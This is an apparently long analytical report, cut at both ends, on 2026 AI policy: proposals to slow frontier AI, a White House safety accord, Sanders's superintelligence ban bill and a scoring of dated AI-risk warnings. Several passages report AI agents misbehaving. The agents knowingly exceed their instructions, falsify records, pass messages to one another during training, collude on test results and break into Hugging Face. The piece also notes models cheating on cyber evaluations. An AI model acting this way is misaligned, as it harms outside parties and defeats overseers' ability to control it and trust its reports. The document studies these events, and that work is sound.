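The parts of the plan that could slow AI the most would take the longest to put in place. A company can let evaluators in within weeks, which allows others to check whether it is keeping its promises but does not by itself slow development. A joint limit on the speed of development needs cooperation between competitors and probably new legal permission, and an agreement with China could take years. If a swarm could take over the internet by spring 2027, only the evaluators are likely to be in place by then. Amodei does not claim that the steps must happen in order, and he expects some to be much harder than others.

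Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. *Hugging Face*, in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, dismisses the proposal as unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI".

### Monitoring without penalties

Karpf's main criticisms of the essay, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), were that outside monitoring does not work without the threat of government penalties and that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic.

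Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He thought the plan was closer to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books. Pay was one reason for his doubts, since he had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that if evaluators earn much less than Anthropic's employees, many will eventually apply to work there, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from investors in the company they are supposed to check. He also cited another writer's argument that METR has no authority over Anthropic except what Anthropic allows.

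The investigation at OpenAI gives this criticism some support. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR depends on good relationships with companies. They acknowledged that their judgement calls in drafting and editing were affected by knowing that a report on a serious incident might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They stood by their conclusions, and the report included findings unfavourable to OpenAI, including that agents knowingly exceeded their instructions and falsified records. Voluntary access can therefore produce valuable evidence, but a developer with more to hide could refuse it.

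Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. In his June essay, Amodei had asked for a law letting the government block the release of a dangerous model, and in September he asked governments to require embedded evaluators. Karpf's narrower complaint is that Amodei wants the government to impose practices Anthropic already follows, which would cost its competitors more than Anthropic. He would prefer regulators that the companies did not help design, and he points to the Federal Trade Commission, which he thinks could already be much more aggressive.

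His claim about profit adds a specific fact to the general suspicion that AI companies gain from their own warnings. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but observed that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman later announced that OpenAI would delay going public until it could make confident safety decisions. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so waiting did not leave it short of money.

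Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replied to this kind of criticism in November without naming Karpf. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Withholding Mythos from the public in April is a good example. He also accepted that there is a real tension in his strategy, because a leading company has more influence over how others behave but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. His reply answers the charge of insincerity better than it answers the complaint about enforcement. On enforcement, he proposes requiring embedded evaluators by law, so that a company could no longer withdraw its consent.

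### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's new name for AI in general, not a term for AI that exceeds human ability. He ordered federal agencies to use the name the same day.

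The accord has four layers of protection for companies that train and release frontier models:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and after release, and ensure that it does not access other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
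- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord's terms fit the summer's failures quite well. The controls apply during training, which is when OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another. A committee that receives reports directly from safety staff could help when a warning does not reach the people in charge, as happened at OpenAI in May. On the day of the signing, while Altman was speaking at an OpenAI event, The New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. By then, three of the six signatories had disclosed incidents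 in which models went beyond their test environments, including four cases at Anthropic.

Nothing in the accord is legally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump, treated the matter as settled and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord also does not limit how fast companies develop AI, which was the main point of Amodei's essay. As Basu describes the terms, companies should press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

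Karpf's objection therefore applies to the accord even more than to the essay, because Amodei had at least asked for legal requirements. State law might make part of the accord enforceable. Signatories don't have to include the accord's audits in their published safety plans, but any that did would have to carry them out, because California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its own plan.

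In June, the administration had acted within days to force Anthropic to withdraw two models over a reported weakness in their safeguards. After agents broke into another company, however, it settled for a promise, probably in part because the signatories could agree on one. The companies could accept controls that they would run themselves, and the president could present the accord as proof that the industry needed no new rules. The White House also made some progress with China that month, taking steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

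### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text and other data. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable, which would slightly slow recursive self-improvement.

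Amodei also outlined a law based on five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits, so that AI never fully takes over the work of improving itself, and would slow frontier development more generally. The speed limits go well beyond his proposals in June. He still considered a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That sets him apart from politicians such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

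The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, meaning the forecasters thought the true effect was about equally likely to be larger or smaller.

It may seem odd that a delay of six weeks would postpone danger by only a few days, but a simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that Anthropic accounts for a quarter of the world's progress towards some dangerous ability, and that postponing one training run slows its contribution by a quarter while its other research continues:

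42 days × 1/4 × 1/4 ≈ 2.6 days

If every developer slowed down by the same amount for six weeks, the postponement would be 10.5 days. The effect could be smaller than these figures suggest, because Anthropic might use the six weeks to prepare a larger or more efficient training run.

The estimate is useful for judging how much time one company can gain by itself. It covers only the training delay, not the pause in releases or the 14-day wait. It also concerns when dangerous capabilities will arrive, whereas Anthropic's stated purpose was to make its models safer and better protected when they do. Two or three days would hardly matter to anyone preparing for a cyberattack, but six weeks of security engineering might matter a great deal if it closed gaps like those OpenAI's agents had found. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic are among the few outsiders who could tell whether it closed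 them.

The figure also leaves out any influence on competitors. Amodei hopes that other companies will copy responsible practices because they compete for employees and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". The delay makes his warning more credible, since Anthropic is giving up some of its lead. But he announced the delay eleven days after the company went public, when investors had already bought its shares, and six weeks is a modest sacrifice for a company warning of possible catastrophe. If competitors do not follow, that sacrifice will have gained very little extra time. Even the 10.5 days in the example is far less than the year or two that Amodei wants for safety research, so his plan depends on governments and competitors agreeing to much longer delays.

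## Bernie Sanders's emergency speech and superintelligence ban

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw superintelligence and halt work on other advanced models until a new government department had written rules for them. No AI company has volunteered to delay its work for that long. On 2 December, Sanders, an independent from Vermont, called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and urged Congress to act at once.

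### What the bill would ban, pause and create

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's main parts. Most of the criticism concerns a further ban on "precursors", which Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) examines.

| Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
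| Ban on precursors | Systems with any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate AI research |
| Temporary pause | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more |
| Federal charters | Companies that build or sell such systems after the pause |

The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command. It would also oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

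The bill's pause uses the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which in Europe triggers only duties such as testing and reporting. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have exempted models up to GPT-4, but this bill would stop new work on models about half that size.

The pause would start as soon as the bill passed, but its end is much harder to predict. It would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and few government departments are ever fully staffed. The Department of Homeland Security began work within months of its founding law in 2002, but it took over 22 existing agencies. A department of AI would have to hire many of its experts from a small pool of qualified testers. A president who liked the pause could also prolong it by leaving posts empty.

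The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee in September, and it has not moved since (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). It expires when the current Congress ends in January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it then. Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will decide which bills get a vote. But most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and President Trump could veto whatever passed. The new majority will probably hold hearings, but a ban is unlikely while Trump is in office.

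### A declaration without legal force

Calling AI a national emergency in a speech has no legal effect, because only the president can formally declare one under the National Emergencies Act. A declaration activates only specific powers that Congress has written into other laws, and the president must name the ones in use. The best known of those laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, deals with threats that come largely from abroad, so it would be an awkward basis for stopping research by American companies.

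In the terms of securitization theory, Sanders claimed that AI threatens human survival and proposed an exceptional measure, but he wanted Congress to decide by an ordinary vote, which did not require emergency powers. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) has the fullest quotations from the speech, though it dates the speech to Tuesday and other reports date it to Wednesday, 2 December. Sanders does not say in any of those quotations when a catastrophe would occur or when it would be too late to prevent one.

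### Harms, experts and extinction

Sanders said that AI could damage jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. Some of these harms have begun, but the largest, "the possible loss of many millions of jobs", is a forecast. These harms are also a weak argument for this bill, because a model far less capable than a human expert can replace some workers or upset a child, and many such models fall below the threshold for the pause.

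Sanders compared AI companies to a toy maker whose product injures children and a restaurant whose food makes customers ill, both of which the authorities would investigate or shut down. Someone has already been hurt in both examples, so they are good arguments for investigating OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. But the argument for banning something nobody has built needs a comparison with rules that apply before any harm, such as those for nuclear plants or new medicines.

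Sanders relied mainly on experts for his warning about extinction. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026), a preview of his prepared remarks, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Meta's Alexandr Wang and more than a thousand signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company employees. Sanders told the Senate that he was "not an expert", and it is reasonable for a legislator to rely on people who are.

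But these experts agree much more about the danger than about the remedy. Amodei opposes a halt, and the employees warned that the world lacks the tools to slow AI deliberately. Their statement is therefore evidence both that a pause may be needed and that it would be hard to carry out.

A few insiders support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes two who endorsed it, a safety researcher at OpenAI and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Speaking out could harm their careers, which makes their sincerity easier to believe than an executive's, but neither gave evidence that an outsider could test.

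The sponsors had used more concrete evidence in September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, cited the Hugging Face incident and quoted the agents' messages to one another, including "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This message probably refers to the experiments in which agents risked their own test results to help the others, a much smaller sacrifice than it suggests out of context. The incident was a real loss of control, but it is weak evidence about whether a future system could disempower humanity.

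The same announcement accused OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of taking no meaningful steps to keep their promises to pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards. This was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had just halted part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay came later. Both delays were very short compared with what Sanders wants, and he can fairly argue that the companies alone decided when they had done enough.

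### The November outages

Sanders also pointed to a series of outages in November that disrupted banking, air travel, email and an internal communications system that the National Security Agency uses. He said they might be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns" in finance, health care, transport, water and electricity.

Trump said he was not worried, and his administration maintained that the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks. In Giella's account, neither side gives a cause. The administration's statement is still compatible with a faulty update, several unrelated attacks, one attacker using AI, or a mistake by a company's own AI agent.

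Large outages can happen without any attack. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting banks and hospitals. How worrying the November outages are therefore depends on how much more likely they would be if AI-assisted attacks were spreading. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that such attacks are already damaging critical services. That estimate should rise to about 18% if the attacks would make outages like November's twice as likely, and stay at 10% if such outages are equally common either way.

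An investigation could settle much of this. Lawmakers have asked Trump to revive the Cyber Safety Review Board, a Biden-era body that examined major security failures, and to have it study the outages. The request is modest, and it is urgent because evidence is lost as companies overwrite logs and repair the affected systems. Until the cause is known, the outages are a good reason to investigate but add very little to the argument for banning superintelligence.

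### "I would rather be safe than sorry"

Sanders admitted that the experts' fears might turn out to be "misplaced", but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". This is a short form of the precautionary argument that society should accept the downsides of a ban that may prove unnecessary, because proof that superintelligence is dangerous might come too late to respond.

The argument can be written as a condition for when a ban is worthwhile:

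p × r × D > C

Here p is the probability of catastrophe without the ban, r is the share of that probability the ban removes, D is the loss from a catastrophe, and C is the loss from the ban, including the benefits people give up. The "rather be safe than sorry" argument emphasizes D, which is enormous, and assumes that r is large and C is bearable.

An example with invented numbers shows why both matter. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, and a ban would delay by ten years medical advances that would save 2 million lives a year. The delay would then result in 20 million deaths.

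| Probability of extinction without the ban | Share of the risk that the ban must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 250%, which is impossible |

Someone who believes the 10% figure should accept even a partly effective ban, while someone who believes 0.1% should reject even a fully effective one, at least when counting only people alive now. Counting future generations makes D far larger and lowers the required share, sometimes to almost zero.

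If a ban stopped the most careful developers and left the field to careless ones, it would make catastrophe more likely. The risk reduction r would then be negative, and a larger harm D would make the ban look worse. However terrible extinction would be, the precautionary argument therefore still depends on how a ban would work in practice.

The sponsors' summary doesn't estimate what would be lost under the bill. The losses from the ban and the pause would also be very different. A permanent ban on superintelligence would give up benefits that nobody has yet, while the pause would immediately stop the leading companies' main work. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, responded on the day the sponsors announced the bill that it would sacrifice real benefits and hand China an advantage "without eliminating the underlying risks". In the formula's terms, ITIF thinks C is high and r is low.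 But eliminating the risks is too high a standard, since in two rows of the table a ban that removes only part of the risk is worth having.

### Enforcement and compliance

The government could probably enforce the pause against the largest developers, whose data centres are hard to hide. Smaller ones would be more difficult. An Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. With a thousand of them, reaching the threshold would take

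10²⁵ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

Many companies and universities could afford that, and newer chips are faster. A higher threshold would leave fewer developers to monitor, but it would also allow more capable models as training methods improved.

The ban on dangerous traits doesn't depend on computing power, but it is difficult to obey because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, when they have already built the forbidden system. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A company that trained a larger version of a model it knew to be dangerous might well be reckless, but one surprised by a new ability probably wouldn't be.

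Foreign compliance is the weakest part of the plan. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. An American law could meet half of Hassabis's condition by stopping every American company at once, which a voluntary agreement can't guarantee, but the law could not stop companies in China.

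The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, and Sanders has called for working with China on AI safety. But the pause would begin before any agreement existed. If Chinese developers were six months behind and kept their pace, they would reach the American level in six months and then pass it. Sanders could reply that an American halt would make it easier to persuade China to stop, or that export controls would slow its developers. Both are possible, but a bill that tied the length of the pause to what other countries did would depend less on either one happening.

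Campaigners are trying to spread the ban to more countries. The campaign group ControlAI supports the British bill that Burnham's government declined to back. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the group is also working with legislators in other countries.

### Whether the bill already bans existing AI

The sponsors narrowed their main definition before introducing the bill. Their summary of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range" of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A critic could plausibly have argued that this included models already on sale. By Stan's account, the bill as introduced requires a system to outperform people in most domains or tasks, which is a much higher bar.

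The list of precursors undoes much of this narrowing. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits, the first of which is the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason points out that when the sponsors introduced the bill, they said today's models can automate research and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. By the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies already have.

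There is also evidence that AI is accelerating research. In early November METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A court could question whether doubling the speed counts as "greatly" accelerating, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

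Reason's reading of the text is persuasive, though the sponsors may not have intended that result. They want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which would make little sense if every model with one were illegal. They could fix the problem by giving developers of existing models a deadline for removing these abilities, or by having the abilities prompt an inspection instead of making them a crime.

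Casar, a Texas Democrat, came closest to answering the charge of overreach in an interview released on 11 November, when he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. He thought this smaller bill might win Republican votes. The idea has unexpected support. Wang, whose company is building advanced AI, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained" self-improvement. Amodei wants a speed limit on it, and Governor Newsom's administration in California wants the power to cap it.

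A narrow law would cost much less because it would need no new cabinet department and would leave most uses of AI alone. It would still have to define "recursive self-improvement", a term the original bill uses once and never defines. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to that bill. A careless definition could also forbid programmers at AI companies from using AI to write code, which they already do. A workable definition would have to specify how much of the research AI may do without a person's approval, and inspectors would need access to the companies' internal work to check that they comply.

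## How warnings with dates have fared

Sanders gave no date for a catastrophe, so his warning cannot be checked against a deadline. Other speakers have given dates, and several of those dates have passed. Their record, if scored fairly, helps somewhat in judging the next deadline.

### How to score a dated warning

Before looking at the outcome, a scorer has to settle the warning's exact wording, the last date on which it can come true, and the event that would count as its coming true.

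Warnings change as people repeat them. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" needed for a biological attack, unless developers adopted suitable safeguards. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal put the timeline at two years and added that "it may be shorter", as The Washington Times (2023) reported. His version left out the safeguards and set the date a year before the end of Amodei's range. In October 2024 Anthropic dated its warning to "about a year ago", although it was fifteen months old. Taken literally, that phrase moves the end of the range from July to October 2026.

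A warning with a date can be about a model gaining an ability or about harm from AI. A model has an ability if it can do something under test conditions. Harm also requires safeguards and defences to fail, and either a person who wants to cause it or an agent that runs out of control. A warning can therefore be right about the ability but wrong about the harm.

The word "could" makes scoring much harder. Someone who says that AI could cause a disaster by 2027 is right if the disaster happens and not clearly wrong if it doesn't. A stated probability helps, because researchers can then calculate a Brier score:

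(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 10% to something that never happened scores 0.01, and one who gave 90% scores 0.81. Even so, one case reveals very little. Suppose a speaker makes a series of unrelated warnings, each with a 10% chance of coming true, and none does. If the 10% figure is right, the chance of such a run is still 12% after 20 warnings, and it falls below 5% only after 29. Very few people have made that many comparable warnings.

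Prevented harm is hard to count because it leaves no victims. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that the company blocked them voluntarily. Nobody can tell how many of the five would have led to a weapon, and it may well be none.

Looking at cases where precautions were missing can help show whether they prevented a predicted harm. Before the year 2000, programmers repaired software that stored years as two digits, and little failed on 1 January. Critics of the spending point out that countries that had prepared much less also had little trouble. Open models allow a similar comparison for AI because users can remove their safeguards. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open models matched the cyber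 abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautioned that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump in ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If they do match it and no wave of attacks follows, safeguards on closed models can't be the main reason such attacks haven't happened.

### Anthropic's warnings of 2023 and 2024

In his 2023 testimony, Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them to arrive. He said bias and false information were already present or about to be. He expected large-scale misuse, above all in biology, in two to three years, and described loss of control as a long-term risk. He only suspected that similar misuse might be possible in cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology.

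The evidence on biology came from six months of work with biosecurity experts. They found that 2023 models could supply, "incompletely and unreliably", some of the hard-to-find steps in making a weapon. Amodei offered senators the details in private, so the public couldn't check them.

He got the date by extrapolating three trends. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or between 32 and 8,000 times over the whole period. The trends were a good reason to expect much stronger models, but he could not infer from them how strong a model had to be before it helped a terrorist.

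In Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, the company urged governments to act within eighteen months because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". This was a deadline for action rather than a forecast of harm, and Anthropic admitted that it didn't know exactly when the real dangers would arrive. It supported the deadline with test scores:

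- On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the best result it cited rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 49% a year later.
- On the hardest section of GPQA, a science exam, scores rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024. Human experts score 81.2%.

The company also conceded that a frontier model still gave would-be attackers only a relatively small advantage over existing software and the internet, but said this advantage was growing rapidly.

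Anthropic's eighteen-month deadline passed on 30 April 2026. By then California and New York had enacted transparency laws, and the EU's duties for the most capable models had begun, although legislators had adopted those duties before Anthropic set its deadline. Congress had passed nothing comparable. Anthropic had asked for transparency, incentives to make safety plans effective, and simple rules. It got most of the transparency it asked for but few of the incentives.

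Mythos Preview appeared 23 days before the deadline. Eighteen months looks like a very good estimate of when cyber risks would become serious. But Anthropic built the model, and in 2024 it wrote that it could already see progress on undisclosed systems, so it was partly forecasting its own product. The federal order on testing came in June 2026, after the deadline, but the delay did no obvious harm because Anthropic had chosen to hold the model back.

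### Cyberattacks

AISI builds simulated company networks, called ranges, and tells a model to break into them. Its 2026 tests are the best public evidence on whether the cyber half of the 2023 warning came true.

| Range and date | Design | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts |
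| The Last Ones, May | Same | Later version of Mythos Preview: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May | Network with industrial equipment | Later version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December | Stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

The April result falls within the period Amodei named, July 2025 to July 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises in which it had to find and exploit a single weakness. No model had solved any exercises at that level before April 2025.

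The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network at the start and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself, but couldn't say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In July AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a solved exercise is good evidence only after someone has checked how the model solved it.

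The December results resolve some of the doubt about stronger networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attack paths that the models found but the testers had not intended. The twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network again had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than planned. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). These tests came too late to count towards the 2023 warning, but they make it unlikely that the April result was a fluke.

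AI-enabled cyberattacks have done much less harm than the models' abilities might suggest. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Amodei called the economic damage "minimal". Neither incident was the misuse "on a grand scale" that he had warned of in 2023.

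Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This counts against predictions of disaster on release day. It is weaker evidence about the models' cyber abilities, because safeguards, early software repairs or criminals' slowness to act could also explain why no catastrophe followed.

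The cyber warning correctly predicted the ability and when it would arrive, but the large-scale harm it warned of has not happened. In 2023, the cyber warning was the less well-supported half of the testimony.

### Biological weapons

The biological half of the warning had more evidence behind it at the time but has held up less well so far. By early 2025 AI models were outscoring biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But a good score on written questions doesn't show that an untrained person could use the model to do the laboratory work.

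Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, and their only training was in safety and how to use AI. Three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy) simulated the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

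Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, and got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

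Results were very different for biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices using them.

These results suggest that the barrier is hands-on skill, but that explanation may be incomplete. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat records from the DNA task. Of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials, 31 used the wrong pieces of DNA or the wrong method, and the models had often advised them badly. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 (41%) succeeded. That figure probably overstates how well the whole group would have done with the right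 DNA and method, since people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled at the bench. More important for the future, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience rather than an experiment.

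The laboratory trial tested models from the start of the period in Amodei's warning. In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues were still looking ahead to trials with stronger models, so there is no comparable evidence for the models of July 2026, when the period ended. No mass-casualty attack using AI is publicly known. The warning about biology is therefore unconfirmed but not refuted, because Amodei warned of a risk if safeguards were missing, and Anthropic and other companies have since added them.

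### Biological warnings that came too early

Blumenthal's shorter version of the warning has held up less well than the testimony. Its deadline passed in July 2025, during the laboratory trial, and the severe biological dangers had not appeared.

Some of the early evidence was weak even by the standards of the time. In a 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training got chatbots to suggest possible pandemic viruses within an hour. The exercise had no comparison group using a search engine. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation published a study that included a comparison group. Teams planned biological attacks with or without a chatbot, and RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were.

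*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argues that this sequence damaged the credibility of the people who had given the warnings. Advocates had used the example of engineered pathogens to make AI risk vivid to politicians. Policy organisations usually hedged, but the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage, and some decision-makers came away with a "much more urgent sense" of the danger than the evidence justified. Studies then found limited risk from existing models, which led to what Leicht calls a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect.

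Leicht works on AI policy and writes from experience, and didn't measure how anyone's trust changed. Still, the account is plausible, and it fits Zoe Lofgren's complaint in 2024 that the evidence behind SB 1047 was thin. Leicht doesn't think the risks are imaginary, and accepts that waiting for a better moment would be wrong if danger could arrive suddenly, without smaller incidents first. Leicht thinks advocates should have put more of their early effort into public testing institutes and less into binding rules. AISI's later tests are a good argument for this view.

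### Election deepfakes in 2024

In June 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, told CNBC that "the 2024 elections are going to be a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from false AI-generated content. Many officials and journalists expected the same. This warning is easier to check than most because elections have fixed dates, although Schmidt didn't say what would count as a mess.

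The technology clearly existed by January 2024, when thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in a faked version of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. But the expected surge in AI-generated election misinformation didn't follow. Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the result of the American election. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. They judged that people could have made content similar to the rest cheaply without AI.

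These findings are limited because Meta was assessing its own platforms and nobody can observe why a voter stayed at home. Prevention may also have helped, since American regulators banned AI voices in unsolicited automated calls within weeks of the New Hampshire incident. But if a dishonest campaign could get much the same effect with ordinary editing software, better control of AI can't explain much of the difference between what was predicted and what happened. The warning was wrong about 2024. It rested on the assumption that making fakes was the hard part, when persuading people to believe them was probably harder. Later elections need a separate assessment because the tools are cheaper and better.

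### Entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The earliest date, May 2026, has passed, and the latest is May 2030.

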